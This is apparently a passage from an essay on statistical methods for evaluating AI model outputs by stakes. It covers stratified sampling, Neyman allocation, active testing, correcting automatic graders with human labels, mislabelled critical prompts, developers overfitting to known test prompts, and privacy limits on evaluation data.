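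When the stakes are equal, the guess matters more. *Position* (2025), a paper on grounding AI evaluation in a theory of capability, proposes asking the model each question a few times, estimating the spread for each, and dividing the remaining queries by Neyman's rule. But a small pilot may contain no failures. If a tester tried 20 critical outputs from model A, there would be a 36% chance that all succeeded. The estimated spread would then be zero, and the rule, applied mechanically, would give the critical group no more tests. *TS-Neyman* (2026) instead revises the split as results come in, using random draws from the range of plausible spreads. This should make it less likely to stop testing a group after a few successes.

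Another approach is to predict where the model will fail. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method in which a second model estimates the loss on each unlabelled item. The tester is more likely to label items with high predicted losses, and reweights the results. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to text classification and typically reduced the estimation error by 25% to 50%, even when the second model was a tenth the size of the model being tested.

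Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* that versions of the method adapted for longer answers did no better than random sampling, because items that the second model wrongly considered easy got very large weights. They instead had a smaller model answer each question ten times, grouped the questions by how much its answers varied, and gave the more variable groups more tests. This saved 22.9% of the labels on average. Their formula adds 0.75 to an estimated spread that can't exceed 0.5, so no group gets more than 1.67 times as many tests for its size as another. This cap limits both the possible gain and the damage from a bad estimate.

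These savings are far smaller than the 930-fold saving above because every question in the benchmarks has the same stakes. Knowing which outputs matter helps a tester far more than knowing which are difficult.

Trusting an automatic grader's confidence can make the estimate worse. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) studied 19 question-answering systems for which people had already judged whether the cited evidence supported each answer. The study grouped the answers by automatic score and assigned 250 human labels per system according to how uncertain the scores were. Compared with a proportional split, the effect on squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the grader was almost certain about one group of answers, so that group received 5 labels instead of 25, although people accepted only 77% of its answers.

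Better estimates for individual systems also didn't guarantee a better choice among them. The uncertainty-based split gave more accurate estimates than the proportional split for 13 of the 19 systems, but it identified the best system in 97.2% of trials, compared with 99.1% for the proportional split.

### Cheap grades with human corrections

An automatic grader can do more than guide the sampling. It can grade thousands of outputs, and people can then grade a few of the same ones to measure its bias. For the average failure rate in one group, the corrected estimate is

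average automatic grade + average of (human grade − automatic grade),

with the first average over all the outputs and the second over those that people also graded. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, make this correction separately in each stratum, since a grader may be reliable on questions with one clear answer and poor on open-ended ones.

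Suppose an automatic grader marks 6% of 10,000 critical outputs from model A as failures. Pharmacists grade another 500 and find 25 failures, or 5%. On those 500, the automatic grader misses one failure and raises five false alarms, so it marks 29 as failures, or 5.8%, which is 0.8 percentage points too high. Subtracting that error from 6% gives a corrected estimate of 5.2%, with a standard error of about 0.5 points. The pharmacists' 500 grades alone would give a standard error of about 1 point, and the pharmacists would have to grade about 1,600 outputs to match the precision of the corrected estimate.

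The correction helps here because the grader disagrees with the pharmacists on only 1.2% of outputs, well below the failure rate. If they disagreed on 5%, the correction would save almost nothing. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) cites a more general result by Dorner and colleagues that such a correction saves at most half of the human labels if the grader is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

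The benefits of grouping and correcting also overlap. Once Liu, Zou and colleagues had divided the outputs into ten groups by automatic score, even the best fixed linear correction reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%. A tester short of time could group the outputs and skip the correction.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) instead uses a small set of human labels to estimate how often the grader catches failures and how often it raises false alarms, then adjusts the final test for both rates.

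### When a critical output looks routine

So far, we have assumed that the tester knows which outputs are critical. Suppose instead that one in 10,000 outputs labelled routine is really critical, perhaps because someone asks about a drug dose in the middle of a request to reword an email. That is about 100 outputs in a million. Their stakes add up to a tenth of those of the 1,000 outputs labelled critical, but 60 routine tests have only a 0.6% chance of including one.

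If model A fails on 5% of these hidden outputs, its true loss rises from 0.52 to 0.57 per output, and the tester will almost always miss the difference. Model A could also fail on half of them, because nobody has tested or trained it on such prompts. Those failures would then do as much harm as all the labelled critical failures, and the true loss would be about 1.02.

Finding a hidden failure makes the estimated loss far too high. Each of the 60 routine tests represents 16,650 outputs, so one hidden critical failure would raise the estimate to about 167, nearly 300 times the true value. The table shows the errors when A fails on 5% of the hidden outputs.

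| Critical tests | Routine tests | Relative error if all labels are right | Relative error with hidden critical outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 (simple random sample) | About 999 | 430% | 410% |
| 940 | 60 | 14% | 510% |
| 752 | 248 | 15% | 250% |
| 500 | 500 | 19% | 180% |

When some critical outputs are hidden, the split that was best in theory is worse than a simple random sample. The tester wouldn't notice, because the error calculated from the results would nearly always still be about 14%.

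Neyman anticipated both parts of this problem. He warned that a wrong adjustment could be worse than sampling in proportion to size. He also considered two kinds of district, one where 60% of people were workers and one where 5% were. If districts of the second kind are numerous enough, they could contain as many workers as the first, so a survey that left them out could miss many workers.

The third row of the table comes from reserving 200 of the 1,000 tests for a random sample of all outputs and dividing the other 800 by Neyman's rule. If the tester reserves a fraction ρ of the tests, every group gets at least 1 − ρ times the number that Neyman's rule would give it, so the variance is at most 1/(1 − ρ) times the minimum if the labels are right. Every group also gets at least ρ times its proportional number, so the variance is at most 1/ρ times that of a proportional split, however wrong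 the labels are. With ρ = 0.2, the variance is at most 25% above the minimum if the labels are right and at most five times that of a proportional split if they are wrong. Without the reserve, there is no limit on how much larger the variance could be than that of a proportional split when the labels are wrong.

In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) set the size of the random part by estimating where the automatic predictions are wrong. They prove that, with enough data and good enough estimates, the result is no worse than either purely random or purely targeted sampling. But a tester who has never seen a hidden critical output has no data for estimating prediction errors on such outputs, so a fixed reserve is safer here.

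The random part can also be weighted towards outputs where a surprise would be harmful. Zhou and colleagues considered how to tell whether an update has made a model more accurate. In their simulations, Neyman allocation needed more human labels as the automatic grader's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%, because it assigned almost no checks to cases where the grader was confident. Their method sets a minimum level of human checking for each prompt, in proportion to how far the true result could fall below the grader's prediction. An evaluator could similarly set a higher minimum for routine prompts that mention medicines or let an agent send money.

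No division of 1,000 tests solves the problem completely, so the tester has to improve the labels. If the tester knew that hidden critical outputs existed but couldn't recognise them, the best split would put 911 tests in the routine group and still leave a relative error of 136%.

Checking a label takes less work than grading an answer, because it only requires reading the prompt. Suppose about a million prompts are labeled routine but 100 of them are actually critical, and a classifier flags 90% of those 100 and 0.1% of the rest. People who read all of the flagged prompts, about 1,090, would find 90 of the critical ones. If they read 1,090 prompts chosen at random instead, they would probably find none. A random check is still worthwhile, because the classifier might miss a whole kind of critical prompt.

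One mislabelled output in 10,000 is probably optimistic. Business surveys also group companies by size, often from outdated records. Favre Martinoz, Haziza and Beaumont report that it is not unusual for 5% to 10% of companies to be in the wrong group. A large company listed as small can then dominate an estimate, just as a hidden critical failure does. Statisticians often respond by reducing the company's value or weight, which makes the estimate more stable but biased. An evaluator of AI outputs should at least report such a failure separately, since it may be the most important result of the test.

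### A design from start to finish

A tester with 1,000 tests could proceed as follows:

1. List the people who could act on the model's outputs or be affected by them, and what each would lose from a wrong answer or a refusal. For an agent, include everything it can change or send.
2. Write rules that sort prompts into groups by stakes, and fix each group's weight before running the model. Have two people apply the rules to the same prompts without consulting each other. Where they disagree, at least one label is wrong.
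3. Measure each group's share of use in a large sample of recent conversations. An error in the critical group's share changes the estimated loss almost in proportion.
4. Reserve about a fifth of the tests for a random sample and divide the rest by Neyman's rule. With rounding, this gives 750 critical tests and 250 routine ones. Choose the prompts within each group at random.
5. Grade the answers without telling the graders which model wrote them. Ask the graders to note any prompt whose stakes look wrong.
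6. Multiply each group's average loss by its share of use and add the results. If 38 of the 750 critical tests and 5 of the 250 routine ones fail, the estimate is 0.51 + 0.02, or 0.53 per output.
7. Report the standard error, which is 0.08 here, together with the failure rate, share and weight of each group, so that readers can apply their own weights. Also report how well the test has checked the labels. If none of the 250 routine prompts turns out to be critical, the rule of three still allows 1.2% of the group to be critical. That would be about 12,000 outputs in a million, twelve times as many as the labelled ones.
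8. After release, look for outputs that had much larger consequences than their labels implied, and revise the rules.

The interval in step 7 can be unreliable if the tester changes the split partway through. When Liu, Zou and colleagues used pilot results to set the later split and then took a simple average of all the labels, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time, depending on the system. Fixing the split in advance avoids this problem.

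Step 8 can also introduce a bias. Complaints and news reports draw attention to failures, so a developer might relabel routine outputs that failed as critical but not similar ones that succeeded, which would exaggerate the critical group's failure rate. The developer should apply any new labeling rule to every output it covers and then draw a fresh sample.

### Stakes that nobody can predict

Some stakes aren't visible in the prompt. A question about past football matches would look routine, and the tester couldn't know that the answer would end up in police advice. No one can reliably predict which posts will spread, either.

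Testers don't have to identify which uses of a prompt will have high stakes, because the model receives the same prompt in every case. If two people send it and only one of them works for the police, the model is equally likely to fail for both. The expected loss for that prompt is then the probability of failure times the average stakes over everyone who sends it. Suppose one routine question in 10,000 leads to a decision with stakes of 10,000, and the rest have stakes of 1. The average is about 2, so raising the weight of every such question from 1 to 2 accounts for the rare case on average.

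The argument fails if the model has other information about the user, such as a system prompt that mentions a police force. It also fails if the mistake itself changes the stakes. For example, people may share an absurd answer because it is absurd. Failures then reach more people than successes, and the prompt's average stakes understate the stakes of a failure. A tester can allow for this by giving more weight to the kinds of failure that have spread before.

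### Training to the labelled cases

A developer that knows which test prompts are labelled critical can train its model on them. Suppose this training cuts model A's failure rate on labelled critical outputs from 5% to 1% but leaves it at 5% on hidden ones. The measured loss falls to 0.12 per output, while the true loss is 0.17. The hidden outputs' share of the true loss rises from 9% to 29%, so the labels become less useful as the model improves on them.

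The same can happen with automatic graders. Fisch and colleagues note that a grader's bias can become much worse when developers tune models to score well with that grader. Berrada and colleagues point out that test data can leak into training, and conclude that evaluators have to keep collecting new data.

Training a model to answer questions about drug doses is still good if it also improves answers to questions outside the test. An evaluator can check this by publishing the test's rules and weights but keeping the prompts secret and drawing new ones each time. If the model fails much more often on new critical prompts than on old ones, it has probably learned the old ones.

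### Privacy

Many high-stakes prompts, such as questions about an illness, a debt or a violent partner, are also private. OpenAI's deployment simulation leaves out business customers and people who opt out of data collection, and both groups may send more of these prompts than other users do. If so, a developer relying on such data will underestimate the critical group's share of use.

A developer can have a classifier count critical prompts without showing the text to anyone, as Anthropic did when models read and rated Claude's conversations. This can measure what share of use is critical, but it doesn't let people check the labels or grade the answers. The developer could write artificial prompts and grade the answers to those, though the model may fail less often on a neatly written question than on one from a frightened parent. Business customers could instead run the tests on their own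 data and report only the number of tests and failures in each group. The developer could combine those counts using the same weights, but it would have to trust each customer's grading.
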